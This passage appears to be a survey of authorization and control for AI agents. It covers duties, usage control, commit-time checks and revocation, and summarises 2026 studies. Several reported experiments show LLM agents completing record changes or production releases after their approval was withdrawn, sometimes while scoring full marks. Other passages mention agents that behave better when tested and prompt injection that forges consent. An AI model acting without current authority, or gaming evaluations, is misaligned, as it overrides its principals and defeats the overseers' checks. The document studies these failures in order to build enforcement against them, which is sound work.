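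Other designs enforce duties more strictly or check the agent's work more closely. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks the agent's "done" call until all required steps are complete. This suits a notice that the agent can send immediately, but it would work poorly for a filing due in 15 days. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) presents an engine for in-car assistants that uses the agent's observations and proposed actions to determine which further actions the policy requires. Such an engine could identify for the agent exactly what is missing.

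*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a way to verify that an agent has completed a required action. Before the agent changes a file, trusted software checks that an identical copy of the original exists, rather than treating a call to a backup tool as proof. (The paper calls this an obligation, although it is really a provision.) The ObligationManager could similarly check for the notice in the CISO's system instead of relying only on a "send" call in the agent's log.

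### When software performs the duty

The software that permits the installation could send the CISO's notice itself, without an agent. Lee and Lee take this approach for dataspaces, in which organizations exchange data under negotiated agreements. Software called a connector decides whether to allow each transfer. The agreements use the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a web standard for writing permissions, prohibitions and duties.

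An ODRL agreement can include a duty to anonymize data before release, but the standard doesn't assign anyone to carry it out, and the connectors that Lee and Lee studied don't alter the data. This arrangement works well enough when the recipient is a company that the provider can sue. An AI agent can't be sued because it has no legal personality, and it may be several delegations removed from the company that signed the agreement.

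Lee and Lee translate each duty into an operation performed by a gateway between the agent and the tool. The gateway removes protected fields before a result reaches the model, sets an expiry date on any copy the call creates, and records the data's origin before releasing the result.

The researchers tested the gateway on certificates of origin, which are trade documents naming the exporter, producer and recipient of goods. In 105 cases with protected names, the material bound for the model always contained those names when only a prompt stated the duty, and never did when the gateway acted. No model ran, so the prompt result confirms only that a prompt can't edit what a tool returns.

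Lee and Lee then added live models in nine configurations. Protected values reached the model in all 439 trials with the duty in the prompt and in none of the 439 with the gateway. Models completed 219 of 220 ordinary tasks under both arrangements, so the gateway did not make them less useful on these tasks. A separate study tested models that had already received the protected values and were restrained only by a prompt. They leaked a value in 52 of 895 adversarial trials, and in 27 of those 52 the model quoted the value while refusing the request.

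When a protected value appeared outside the named fields, such as in a free-text remark, the gateway let it through in all seven cases that the researchers could score. A hospital would have the same problem with clinical notes, because removing the "patient name" field doesn't remove the patient's name from the text of a note.

Lee and Lee credit the idea of software that performs duties in this way to two decades of research on usage control, which concerns rules that continue to apply after access. They note that dataspace systems already perform such duties in production. They add a direct path from the contract to the agent's tools. When they added a term for suppressing a class of fields to the agreement's vocabulary, the duty passed through a real negotiation to the gateway without anyone rewriting it by hand.

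The two designs would work well together. AgenticRei's engine could determine which duties apply and whether a dispensation waives any of them, and a gateway could then perform any remaining duties that need no judgment. Joshi and colleagues say they are working on automating the enforcement of obligations where possible.

### Do other policy engines lack duties?

Joshi and colleagues write that Cedar and Rego, another widely used policy language, have no construct for obligations, and that they know of no production engine that attaches a duty to a permission as AgenticRei does. Their abstract also wrongly groups XACML with languages that only permit and prohibit. XACML has obligations, as they show in their own discussion of related work. Axiomatics, which sells authorization software, also describes obligations in the policy language ALFA.

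Their claim about Cedar is correct in a narrow sense. According to the Cedar 4.5 reference, an application asks whether a request is authorized and acts on an "allow" or "deny". Policy authors can attach annotations, such as one called "advice" in the documentation's example. These don't affect the decision, but an application can read them and act on them. Millstone and colleagues used annotations to tell their proxy what to mask and which calls to hold for approval. Their software collects annotations from every permission that applies, so it avoids losing a duty by stopping at the first Permit.

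Cedar doesn't detect when an application ignores an annotation. It also doesn't track which duties are outstanding, so the application has to. Paier and Miculan created Strobilus, a companion language, because most policy languages can't handle such changing information directly.

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent. According to its documentation, a decision can be any structured data, including lists, so a policy could return "allow" with a list of duties and their deadlines. The application would still have to interpret the list and perform the duties. Joshi and colleagues describe a clumsier workaround, in which the policy author writes a separate rule to check whether an earlier logging event occurred, but Rego doesn't require this.

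A newer standard, AuthZEN, defines how enforcement points and decision points communicate, whatever policy language they use. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) allows a decision to carry obligations in an optional field, but leaves the field's format and meaning to each implementer. An enforcement point that can't interpret the field "MAY choose to reject the decision". Because the enforcement point may also open the record anyway, the final specification is weaker on this point than XACML.

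In March 2026, the working group discussed a stricter rule for version 1.1. *Call notes* (Tulshibagwale, 2026) lists candidate duties, including notifying someone, involving a human and keeping logs for no more than a set number of days. Babeanu argued in *Obligations and Advices* (2026) that an enforcement point must refuse access if it can't carry out an obligation. Gazitt wanted an optional add-on in which both sides first declare what they support, partly because older enforcement points wouldn't recognize the new duties. Babeanu liked the add-on idea but saw nothing to negotiate. Even under his stricter rule, an enforcement point could only promise to delete logs on time.

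In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026), the body behind AuthZEN, announced two working drafts on the steps before a permit. One covers the checks required for an agent's tool calls, and the other covers requests that policy can't authorize yet. In the foundation's example, an agent attempts a vendor payment above a threshold and learns that the payment needs approval. After a manager approves it, the decision point evaluates the policy again before the payment goes ahead.

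## Usage control: permission checked while data is in use

A duty that falls due after access is hard to enforce because the agent already has the data. Park and Sandhu's *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004) focuses on an earlier period, when someone is still using the data and the system can still cut them off. In traditional access control, they write, access "persists for some duration without any further checks" once the system grants it. Their model, usually written UCON-ABC, adds checks during use. ABC stands for authorizations, obligations and conditions.

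### Three kinds of check

An authorization depends on attributes, which are facts about the requester or the data. An obligation is something that someone must do. A condition concerns the surroundings, such as the time of day. The system can check each of them before use, during use or both. For the referral agent, the checks might look like this:

| | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The record belongs to the patient on the referral order | The patient has not withdrawn consent |
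| Obligation | The clinician confirms the order | The clinician confirms after every ten records that the work should continue |
| Condition | The clinic is open | The records system is not under attack |

Bettini and colleagues would call an obligation that must be met before use a "provision". Park and Sandhu call a duty that falls due later, such as deleting a copy after 30 days, a "global obligation". They leave it out of the core of UCON-ABC because it can affect only future requests.

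Obligations during use are more promising for agents because the monitor can withhold the next record until someone fulfils them. These obligations can also be assigned to someone other than the requester, as with the clinician's confirmation in the table.

Attributes can also change as a result of use, without an administrator changing them. A system that sells e-books on prepaid credit deducts the price before the customer reads. A music library that charges by the hour adds up the time after each session. A system that disconnects whoever has been idle longest has to update the time of each user's last activity during use.

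Three kinds of check, two times to make them and four options for updating attributes (never, before, during or after use) give 24 combinations. Park and Sandhu keep 16. They drop six because checking a condition never changes an attribute. They drop two more, in which attributes change during a use that is checked only beforehand, because the system could make those updates just as well after the use ends.

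### The formulas for "allowed" and "stopped"

An authorization before use has this form:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here s is the subject (the requester), o is the object (the data) and r is the right, such as reading. ATT(s) and ATT(o) are the attributes of the subject and object, and preA is the test that the system applies to them. The arrow means that the system allows the use only if the test is passed. Passing may not be sufficient, so a hospital can add further rules.

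An authorization during use needs two lines. The first sets no test at the start:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ true

The second stops the use if the ongoing test, onA, fails (the sign ¬ means "not"):

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Obligations and conditions follow the same pattern, with tests called onB and onC. Most real policies would combine a test at the start with one during use.

### Twelve records, then a withdrawal

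Suppose the referral agent may read up to 20 records from one patient's file in a referral session, as long as the patient consents. (Whether the law requires consent for a referral is a separate question.) Let s be the session, f the patient's file and d a single record. The session is one long use, with these rules:

- allowed(s, f, open) ⇒ consent(f) = yes
- preUpdate: count(s) = 0 and active(s) = yes
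- stopped(s, f, open) ⇐ consent(f) ≠ yes
- postUpdate: active(s) = no

Each read is a short use within the session:

- allowed(s, d, read) ⇒ d belongs to f, active(s) = yes and count(s) < 20
- preUpdate: count(s) = count(s) + 1

The patient withdraws consent after the twelfth read:

| Event | Count | Consent | Session active | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session opens | 0 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
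| The agent requests record 1 | 0 → 1 | Yes | Yes | Allowed, because 0 < 20 |
| The agent requests record 12 | 11 → 12 | Yes | Yes | Allowed, because 11 < 20 |
| The patient withdraws consent | 12 | No | Yes → No | The monitor stops the session |
| The agent requests record 13 | 12 | No | No | Refused |

Without the withdrawal, the agent could have read eight more records. The monitor would have refused a 21st, because it allows a read only when the agent has read fewer than 20 records.

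The system should check the count before each read, because a check during the read might catch the 21st record only after the agent had received part of it. Consent needs an ongoing check because the patient can withdraw it at any time. In one of Park and Sandhu's hospital examples, consent is an obligation that the patient fulfils before an operation. If the referral policy treated consent that way, a withdrawal would have no effect on an open session, because the system would already have made its only consent check.

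Stopping a session can also leave a task half done. The agent has 12 records, and the patient's allergy may be in the 15th. If the agent can still finish the letter, the specialist may receive a summary that seems complete but covers only part of the file. The host should therefore cancel the draft when the monitor stops the session.

### How long the stop takes

In UCON-ABC, the ongoing test has to stay true the whole time the data is in use. Park and Sandhu expect real systems to check it at intervals or after certain events, and they leave the details to whoever builds the system.

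The interval between checks matters more for an agent than for a person because an agent reads faster. Suppose the monitor checks consent every 30 seconds and the agent reads a record every two seconds. If the patient withdraws consent just after a check, the agent can read all eight remaining records in 16 seconds, before the next check stops it. A clerk who spent two minutes on each record would open at most one more before that check.

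The simplest fix is to add consent(f) = yes to the rule for each read. Judging by AgenticRei's speed, an extra check per tool call would probably be fast enough. The hospital would still need the ongoing check to interrupt long downloads and close the session.

Neither check helps until the withdrawal reaches the monitor. If the patient signs a withdrawal form at 10:00 and a clerk enters it at 10:40, the agent can keep using the data for 40 minutes after consent was withdrawn. The total delay includes recording the change, sending it to the monitor, waiting for the next check and stopping the use. Recording the change could easily take the longest, and better software may do little to shorten it.

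Another problem arises when an agent makes several tool calls at once. If the count is 19 and two requests arrive together, both may pass the check that the count is below 20, and the agent ends up with 21 records. To prevent this, the monitor has to check and raise the count in one indivisible step. *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies concurrency, continuous control and obligations as difficulties in defining exactly how a practical system should behave.

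### What implementers changed

According to Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the XACML extension U-XACML and the implementations that followed it brought continuous checks into policy engines and distributed systems.

UCON+, a later line of work, responds to two limits of the original model. In the thesis *Extensible Model and Policy Engine for Usage Control and Policy-Based Governance*, Hariri (2024) argues that the fixed sequence of before, during and after doesn't suit every application. In UCON+, policies define the stages and the moves between them. Hariri used this in a data hub with stages based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, such as collection, retention, processing and destruction. Policies control how people may use the data at each stage.

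The other limit is that UCON-ABC lets attribute values change but has no mechanism for deciding which ones to trust, which is a problem when they come from outside parties. UCON+ adds policies that govern the values before the engine relies on them. For the referral session, the monitor should keep the count itself and read the patient's consent status only from the hospital's own register. Otherwise, a prompt injection could make the agent falsely report that the patient had consented again.

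Usage control still isn't a standard feature of authorization software. Casbin's documentation page *Usage Control (UCON)* says the open-source authorization library doesn't support it in its core, and refers developers to a separate extension for sessions and continuous monitoring. A hospital that wants these checks may have to build part of the system itself.

### Can anyone prove that the rules are safe?

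When attributes change with use, one access can make another possible. An administrator may therefore want to know whether any sequence of permitted steps could give a particular requester a particular right. Researchers call this question the safety problem.

Zhang, Sandhu and Parisi-Presicce (2006), in *Safety Analysis of Usage Control Authorization Models*, proved that no algorithm can determine for every policy whether a subject can ever get a given right, even when the system checks authorizations only before use. Rajkumar and Sandhu, in *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Identifier Attribute Domains*, describe a short proof of a related result. In this proof, a subject and an object each have one text attribute, which starts empty. Each rule adds one piece of text to the subject's attribute and another to the object's. A final rule grants the right if the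 two texts match and aren't empty. Whether the subject can ever get the right is then an instance of the Post correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

The problem becomes solvable if every attribute has a finite number of possible values. The referral agent's count has 21 and consent has two. But the policy also compares patient numbers, which are unlimited in a system that can always add patients. Rajkumar and Sandhu proved that safety is decidable for policies that use only such identifiers, with tight restrictions on how they change. Adding even one attribute with finitely many values made it undecidable. The referral policy needs both kinds, and they describe finding a decidable model that combines them as an open problem.

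Zhang and colleagues left ongoing checks for later work. Researchers have since solved some restricted versions of the problem, but one allows no new subjects, and another allows new files but no new active subjects, such as processes. Neither result covers a main agent that starts sub-agents, because each sub-agent is a new active subject.

This doesn't by itself make the referral policy unsafe, and the policy is small enough for a person to analyse by hand. But the count resets to zero when a session opens, so an agent can read another 20 records by opening a second session for the same order. The hospital could fix this by attaching the count to the referral order.

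### The twelve records the agent still has

Stopping the session protects the 13th record but not the first 12. UCON defines no checks after use because, as Zhang and colleagues write, there is "no control after a subject finishes an access on an object".

How long the monitor must keep checking consent depends on when the use ends. If each read is a separate use, it ends when the tool returns the record, perhaps a fraction of a second after it began. But the text stays in the agent's context, and the language model works from it at every later step. It makes more sense to treat the use as lasting until the host clears the context, and to keep checking consent until then. The monitor must then be able to act on the host as well as on the database. Park and Sandhu found the same requirement in digital rights management, where a seller who wants to control a file after delivery needs a trusted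 monitor on the customer's device.

By the time the patient withdraws consent, the data may be in several places:

| Where the data is | What the hospital can still do |
|---|---|
| The agent's context and the session transcript | End the session and delete both, if the hospital runs the host |
| The agent's long-term memory | Delete every entry the session wrote after the first read |
| A draft letter | Prevent anyone from signing or sending it, then delete it |
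| A second agent's context on the same host | End that agent's session and delete its output |
| Another company's system | Request deletion and rely on the company's agreement |
| A letter already sent | Tell the specialist about the withdrawal |

The host should discard everything added to the context since the first read, even though this loses useful work. If it deleted only the tool results, it would miss sensitive data that the agent may have written elsewhere, such as "patient takes warfarin" in its plan. The host should keep the access log, which shows which 12 records the agent read.

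To find the copies, the hospital has to know which material came from the file. Park and Sandhu use the term "derivative object" for anything created when someone exercises a right on another object. Their usual example is a log of the songs a customer has played, and they want such objects controlled just as the originals are. An agent's summary of a test result also fits the definition. The host could add the patient's number as a label to everything the session writes after the first read, then apply the consent check to every labelled item. This would also catch harmless notes, such as the specialist's opening hours, but losing those is better than failing to catch a copied diagnosis.

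Even before it deletes any data, the hospital's enforcement point can also refuse every message, file and hand-off from a session that has read the withdrawn file. The agent then still has the data but can't pass it on through its tools.

A hospital that runs the agent's host can delete what the agent remembers, but it is better to give the agent less data in the first place. If the agent needs to know whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, a tool can check the record and return only the answer. If permission is later withdrawn, the hospital then only has to delete that one fact instead of an entire record.

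### Permission that depends on evidence

UCON-ABC checks the attributes that a policy's author thought to include. Shajari proposes that the system also keep checking whether the evidence for trusting an agent still applies. Suppose a hospital tested its referral agent with one language model, and the supplier then switches to another. The agent's name, role and credentials stay the same, but the test results, though genuine, describe the system before the switch.

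The proposal, called assurance-conditioned continuous authorization, therefore separates valid evidence from applicable evidence. Evidence that is both can support a claim, such as "this agent handles records reliably", and a policy turns supported claims into permissions. In slightly simplified notation:

A_eff = F(A, X, E*, C, P), with A_eff ⪯ A

A is the most the agent's principal will permit, and A_eff is what the agent may do now. X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, E* is the valid and applicable evidence, C is the set of supported claims, and P is the policy. The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive than", so good evidence can restore permissions but cannot raise the principal's limit. Whenever A_eff changes, the system advances a version number so that it can reject an action approved under the old permissions.

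Shajari tested the idea on a trading agent with a simulated broker. The principal's limit was $30,000 per order, and in normal markets the policy let the agent place orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered a state that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose simulated trades. Its permissions returned when the market went back to normal. A more tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live after the same change, with a limit of $5,000. Changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect on the agent's permissions, as intended. In another test, the system rejected an order approved before the agent's permissions shrank, and the order never reached the broker.

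These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but not that it would detect a real market shift in time, because the researcher fed each change directly into the system. The design has the same weakness as the consent form waiting on a clerk's desk, since a change that nobody observes leaves the old permissions in place. Shajari acknowledges this, but the study didn't measure how long detection takes.

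The evidence can also be misleading. An agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in use, so even valid and applicable results could overstate how safe it is. An attacker could fake signs of trouble to make a working agent lose its permissions. Shajari raises both problems but does not test defences against either.

It isn't clear how much the proposal adds to ordinary usage control. A UCON-ABC policy could treat the language model's version as an attribute and stop the agent when the version changes. The proposal is meant to improve on this by tracing which permissions depend on which evidence, but someone still has to declare those links. Shajari didn't compare the proposal with a well-built system in which developers map each type of change to the affected permissions by hand, and doesn't claim that it takes less work. For a hospital with one referral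 agent, it is probably enough to suspend the agent when its language model changes and restore its access after new tests.

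## Approvals withdrawn while an agent is working

A usage-control monitor can interrupt a reading session because the session takes time, but a payment happens all at once and can't be stopped partway. The payments agent might receive an approval at 10:00 and spend five minutes preparing the payment, and the approval could lapse before the agent sends it at 10:05. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied this interval and proposed checking the approval again at the commit point, the last moment when a system can still prevent an action from taking effect.

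### Approvals that did not match the action

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (vendors' notices about flaws they have fixed) for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In every case, the product could do something lasting that went beyond what a person or policy had approved.

In twelve cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. Cursor showed users a command to approve but hid the arguments that would run with it. OpenClaw accepted an approval for a file transfer on one machine as permission for the same transfer on another. Claude Code users could approve a plugin at one exact version of its code and get different code from a branch with the same name.

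In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it was based on had changed. For example, OpenClaw would run a script under an existing approval even if someone had rewritten the script since. It would also carry out an approved action if the operator tightened the policy while the action was waiting in a queue.

The approvals in the twelve mismatches were still in force, so checking for that would not have caught the mismatches. The system also has to compare the approval with the action it is about to take. Vendors mostly fixed these flaws by adding checks for individual facts, such as whether a script still matches the approved copy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such flaws are in other products.

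### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro's rule, called commit-time authorization, is that at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact action at the commit point. A justification can have five parts. For a $40,000 payment to a supplier, they might be:

| Part | What the system checks | In the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is still in force and names this action | The finance manager has not withdrawn the approval |
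| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | The supplier's bank details have not changed since the manager approved |
| Dependency | Everything that had to happen first has happened | The match with the purchase order is complete |
| Binding | The action about to run is the approved one | The invoice, supplier and amount are the same |
| Eligibility | The route to the action is still open | Nobody has cancelled the payment run |

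Every policy needs a grant and a binding. The policy's author decides whether an action also needs the other three.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. If J stands for a justification and p for a part, the rule has the form

∃J ∀p: p passes in J

which means "there is one justification in which every part passes". A careless check tests ∀p ∃J instead, meaning "for every part, there is some justification in which it passes". The two formulas look alike, but the careless one can approve an action that nobody currently approves.

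### How two true facts can add up to a wrong payment

In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent wants to change the status of ticket 42 in a support system. Two people have approved the change at different times:

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes | No, its owner revoked it |
| Given for | Version 7 of the ticket | Version 8 of the ticket |
| Current version | 8 | 8 |
| Covers the change now? | No, the ticket has changed | No |

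A part-by-part check first tests whether an approval is in force, and approval 3 is. It then tests whether anyone approved the change for the current version, which approval 4 shows. Both conditions are met, so the change goes through, even though no approval in force covers version 8.

The same mistake could be expensive if the payments agent made it. Suppose a finance manager approves a $40,000 payment while version 7 of the supplier's record is on file. Someone then changes the bank account, creating version 8 of the record. A second manager approves the payment against version 8, calls the supplier, and learns that it never changed banks. The second manager withdraws their approval, but nobody withdraws the first one. A part-by-part check would then combine the first manager's approval with the bank details the second manager had approved, and the agent would send $40,000 to the new account.

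Commit-time authorization prevents this by labelling each piece of evidence with the justification it belongs to and not combining evidence from different justifications. It also avoids unnecessary refusals. If a third manager approves the payment against a corrected record, the payment can go ahead despite the two invalid approvals.

A simpler defence is to put the bank account number in the approval, so that nobody can separate the two. A company that designs its own approval form should probably do that. The labels are more useful when the approval and the supplier's details come from different systems. None of the 17 advisories involves this kind of mixing, which appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed.

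### What agents do when approval disappears

A capable agent might notice by itself that an approval no longer holds. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to records on local services. The system prompt told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent had started preparing or writing the change, the software withdrew the approval or altered one of its conditions.

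Some runs gave the agent no signal. In others, a notice arrived with the result of its preparation, or the agent had a tool for checking the approval's status. Each model did 36 runs of each kind without a protective check at the destination. These are the runs in which it completed the task through an unauthorized change:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
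| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's cybersecurity filter refused some of the runs.)

The no-signal column makes the agents look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs they could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have revealed it, but every model still went ahead in more than half of the runs its provider answered.

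Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's failures with a notice happened because it sent the change together with the preparation, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped GPT by far the most, probably because GPT used it regularly. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12 and improved much less.

Developers who look only at task success could miss agents that keep acting after an approval is withdrawn. In a separate test on three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, four of the models changed customers' orders or addresses after permission was withdrawn. The official scorer gave all twelve runs full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

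### Twelve revoked releases

Another experiment used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each model had to fix an old bug in a Python library, test the fix and publish it. After the agent read the approval for publishing to production, the owner revoked that approval without telling the agent.

GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all twelve of their runs when an ordinary check confirmed only that the code repository was in the expected state. Their code passed its tests. None of twelve matching runs reached production when a protected destination checked the approval in the same step as publishing.

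It is hardly surprising that a check which ignores approvals fails to enforce them. The more useful result is what the agents did after a refusal. In eleven of the twelve protected runs, they published to a staging area that had its own approval, and in one they stopped. Their instructions named staging as the fallback, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would find a permitted alternative by themselves. (Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing anything.)

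### When the model has no chance to check

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it, but then runs the call without checking whether anything else has changed. Santos-Grueiro ran 25 trials in which an owner changed something during the pause. In the 23 trials that got as far as running the approved call, LangChain applied all 28 changes that had been waiting for approval, without valid authority. When Santos-Grueiro added a check before the tool ran, the check blocked all 28 in the matching trials.

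In these trials, the model had no turn between the owner's change and the tool call, so even a perfectly careful model would have failed. A notice in the model's input would also have arrived too late.

In a larger set of 120 LangChain runs, the protected version applied all 62 changes that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. Some of the refusals would annoy users, because the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket. An approval lapsed when someone edited a field that the agent had never read. When an agent submitted two approved changes together, the first one updated the ticket and invalidated the approval for the second.

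The referral agent would have the same trouble if a clinician's approval of a letter depended on the whole patient record. A nurse could void the approval by entering a routine blood pressure reading. The hospital should instead tie the approval to the facts the letter uses, such as test results.

A person's refusal can also fail to stop an action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four public workflows for the automation tool n8n carried out protected actions after someone had clicked "Reject". In the same audit, agents left 7 of 300 approved tasks unfinished.

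### Approvals held in another system

A database that stores both the approvals and the data can check an approval and write a change in one indivisible step. But many companies keep approvals in a separate system, so an approval can be withdrawn after the payment system checks it but before the change is written.

In Santos-Grueiro's remedy, called a reservation, the approval system checks that the approval is still in force and issues a single-use permit for one exact action, with an expiry time. The destination uses up the permit in the same step as it writes the change. In 300 trials across several designs, checking only the ticket's version never caught a withdrawn approval. Checking with the approval system again caught earlier withdrawals but missed any that came after that check, and only the design with reservations stopped the action in both cases.

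A reservation remains valid after someone withdraws the approval behind it. If a reservation lasts ten seconds and the finance manager withdraws approval after one, the payment can still go through during the remaining nine. A shorter reservation reduces this risk but may expire before a legitimate payment finishes.

Santos-Grueiro's prototype, CommitGate, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds for the whole sequence, a trivial delay for a supplier payment. That was on average less than a millisecond longer than a simpler program that enforced the same rule, but the difference is only CommitGate's added overhead, not the full time spent checking. Competition for the same record matters more than this delay. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 had outdated approvals.

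### What the computer-checked proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties of the design in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs show that:

- the system always selects one complete justification and never assembles one from parts of others;
- every change in any sequence of events had a valid justification when it took effect, provided that all changes pass through the protected destination and each check is part of the same step as the change;
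- a reservation works only once and only for the action it names.

A further result for the ticket example is that every accepted justification includes a live approval given for the current version, provided that the policy requires a premise, the systems that issue evidence are honest, and no two justifications share an identifier.

The proofs apply to a mathematical model, and nobody has proved that the Python programs match it. The model doesn't cover crash recovery or policy changes. The prototypes for approvals held in another system don't meet all the conditions for the result about current versions.

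The hardest assumption to satisfy in practice is probably that the policy lists every fact that matters. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested a similar design on 10,302 cases with and without relevant changes. A check at approval time let through all 4,403 invalid actions. A full check at the commit point blocked all of these and allowed all 5,899 valid ones.

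Shu then used a broader set of attacks written by other researchers. Shu's design let through 25% of the invalid actions, and a reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's let through 44.5%. The attacks included changes to facts that these designs didn't track, such as where a piece of data came from, and no commit-time check can protect a fact that its policy leaves out. Santos-Grueiro objects that 44.5% isn't a fair score for the original design because the reimplementation used a different policy and destination.

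### Why stopping an agent may not stop its work

An agent that has worked for hours may have left pending actions in many places, such as a queue, a scheduled job or another agent's task list. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, ask how an operator can know that none of these actions will take effect after approval is withdrawn.

Suppose the payments agent queues a $9,000 payment for the evening, and the accounts department then discovers that the invoice is fake. Three obvious responses can all leave the payment alive:

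- **Cancel the task.** In MCP and in A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, cancellation is a request. A reply confirms that the other system received the request or tried to act on it, but the work may continue.
- **End the agent's process.** The queue runs separately and still holds the payment.
- **Revoke the agent's token.** This blocks new requests that use the token. But the queue has already accepted the payment and may never check the token again, and the agent may have used the token to obtain another one.

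Doing all three doesn't close the gap, because the payment stays in the queue. The problem with cancellation is widespread. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks and found that in each one, at least one kind of tool could still complete an action after the caller had seen the run cancelled.

Message systems can have the same problem. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found it in Kafka, which companies use to pass data between programs. A request that Kafka had authorized earlier could still write data even after every server in the test had applied a revocation. In NATS, another message system, the queue could appear empty while a worker was still acting on a message from it. Santos-Grueiro's fix for Kafka blocks new requests and waits for earlier ones to finish before reporting the revocation complete.

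### Cutting off one source of authority

Zhu and Wang trace each piece of work back to its root, the original grant of authority that the work depends on. Their goal is "root-scoped quiescence", a state in which a withdrawn root can no longer cause any new protected action. For the fake invoice, the procedure would work roughly like this:

1. The authorization system retires the root in one permanent step. From then on, nobody can use it to issue or extend permissions.
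2. Every system that can make an action take effect, including the bank's payment system, installs a fence. The fence refuses any action that relies on the retired root.
3. Each system accounts for the work it still holds under that root, such as tasks, tokens and queued payments. Every message between systems must also have a record showing that the recipient accepted or rejected it, or that it expired.
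4. A verifier combines these reports. If they are complete and show no remaining route to a new action, it issues a certificate.

The message records are necessary because two accurate reports can miss a payment. While the payment is travelling between the two systems, the sender's outbox and the receiver's inbox may both be empty.

The root's retirement and the fences can't all take effect at the same instant, so the bank might accept the $9,000 payment just before its fence is in place. The bank then has to produce a receipt, and the certificate accounts for the payment without reversing it.

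The procedure also lets work continue when it has another valid source of authority. Suppose a second agent matches invoices for both the accounts department and the auditors, and the accounts department withdraws its approval. If either department's authority is enough, the system can move the job to the auditors' authority without changing the operation or widening its effects. It has to make the switch explicitly, because otherwise the agent could keep using the withdrawn authority under a new label. If the job needs both departments' authority, it has to stop.

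### The 17 test cases and the verdict "indeterminate"

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases. Seven of them tried to carry out an action late:

| What the operator did | Late actions that took effect |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Retired the root but installed no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Retired the root and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |
| Did both, then restarted the system | 0 of 1 |
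| Did both while another process held outdated information | 0 of 1 |

The remaining ten covered matters such as unfinished work, messages in transit, missing evidence and shared authority. All 17 gave the expected result. A separately written checker produced the same results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

These results support the claim that the fence stops late actions, since the same scheduled action succeeded without it. But the tests ran on a local prototype with no real bank, queue or outside agent service. A real deployment would need every such service to list its outstanding work and enforce a fence, and the tests don't show how many services could do both.

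The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means complete evidence shows that the root can cause no new protected actions. "Not quiescent" means the verifier found something still alive. "Indeterminate" means the evidence is insufficient to decide, as in the two cases with missing evidence. (XACML uses the same word when the evaluation of a policy fails.) An operator can't turn "indeterminate" into "quiescent" by waiting for a timeout.

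Zhu and Wang prove that better software at the operator's end can't always remove this uncertainty. Suppose an outside service has either finished its work or scheduled one last action for midnight. If the service offers no way to inspect or block that action, the two cases look identical from outside, so no verifier can always tell which one holds.

A hospital whose referral agent uses such a service should treat "indeterminate" as "still running". The hospital can avoid the problem by choosing services that let it block outstanding work, or by running final actions, such as sending letters, on its own systems.

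### A bank ledger

Commit-time checks suit payments best when one database holds the approval, the supplier's details and the ledger. The bank can then check the approval and record the payment in a single transaction, so the manager cannot withdraw approval between the two steps. A withdrawal stops the payment only if it comes before the transaction.

Withdrawing approval is harder to handle when a payment goes through an outside provider. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that makes its last authorization check when it records a request as submitted. If a manager withdraws approval after that, the system grants no further authority, but it doesn't recall the request.

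The provider's reply may also get lost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of a payment request whose response never arrives. If the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, it may pay twice. When their system can't establish an outcome, it marks the outcome "indeterminate" and halts the work that depends on it. AID-Guard keeps counting the approval as used until the provider confirms the result. It allows a replacement only after the provider confirms that no payment occurred and that the original request can't take effect later.

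Tong and colleagues tried this with the payment company Stripe, in a test mode that moves no money. All 210 main trials went as expected. They also sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time in 30 trials and saw no duplicate payments. The cancellation won every time, so we can learn little from these 30 trials about what happens when the confirmation arrives first.

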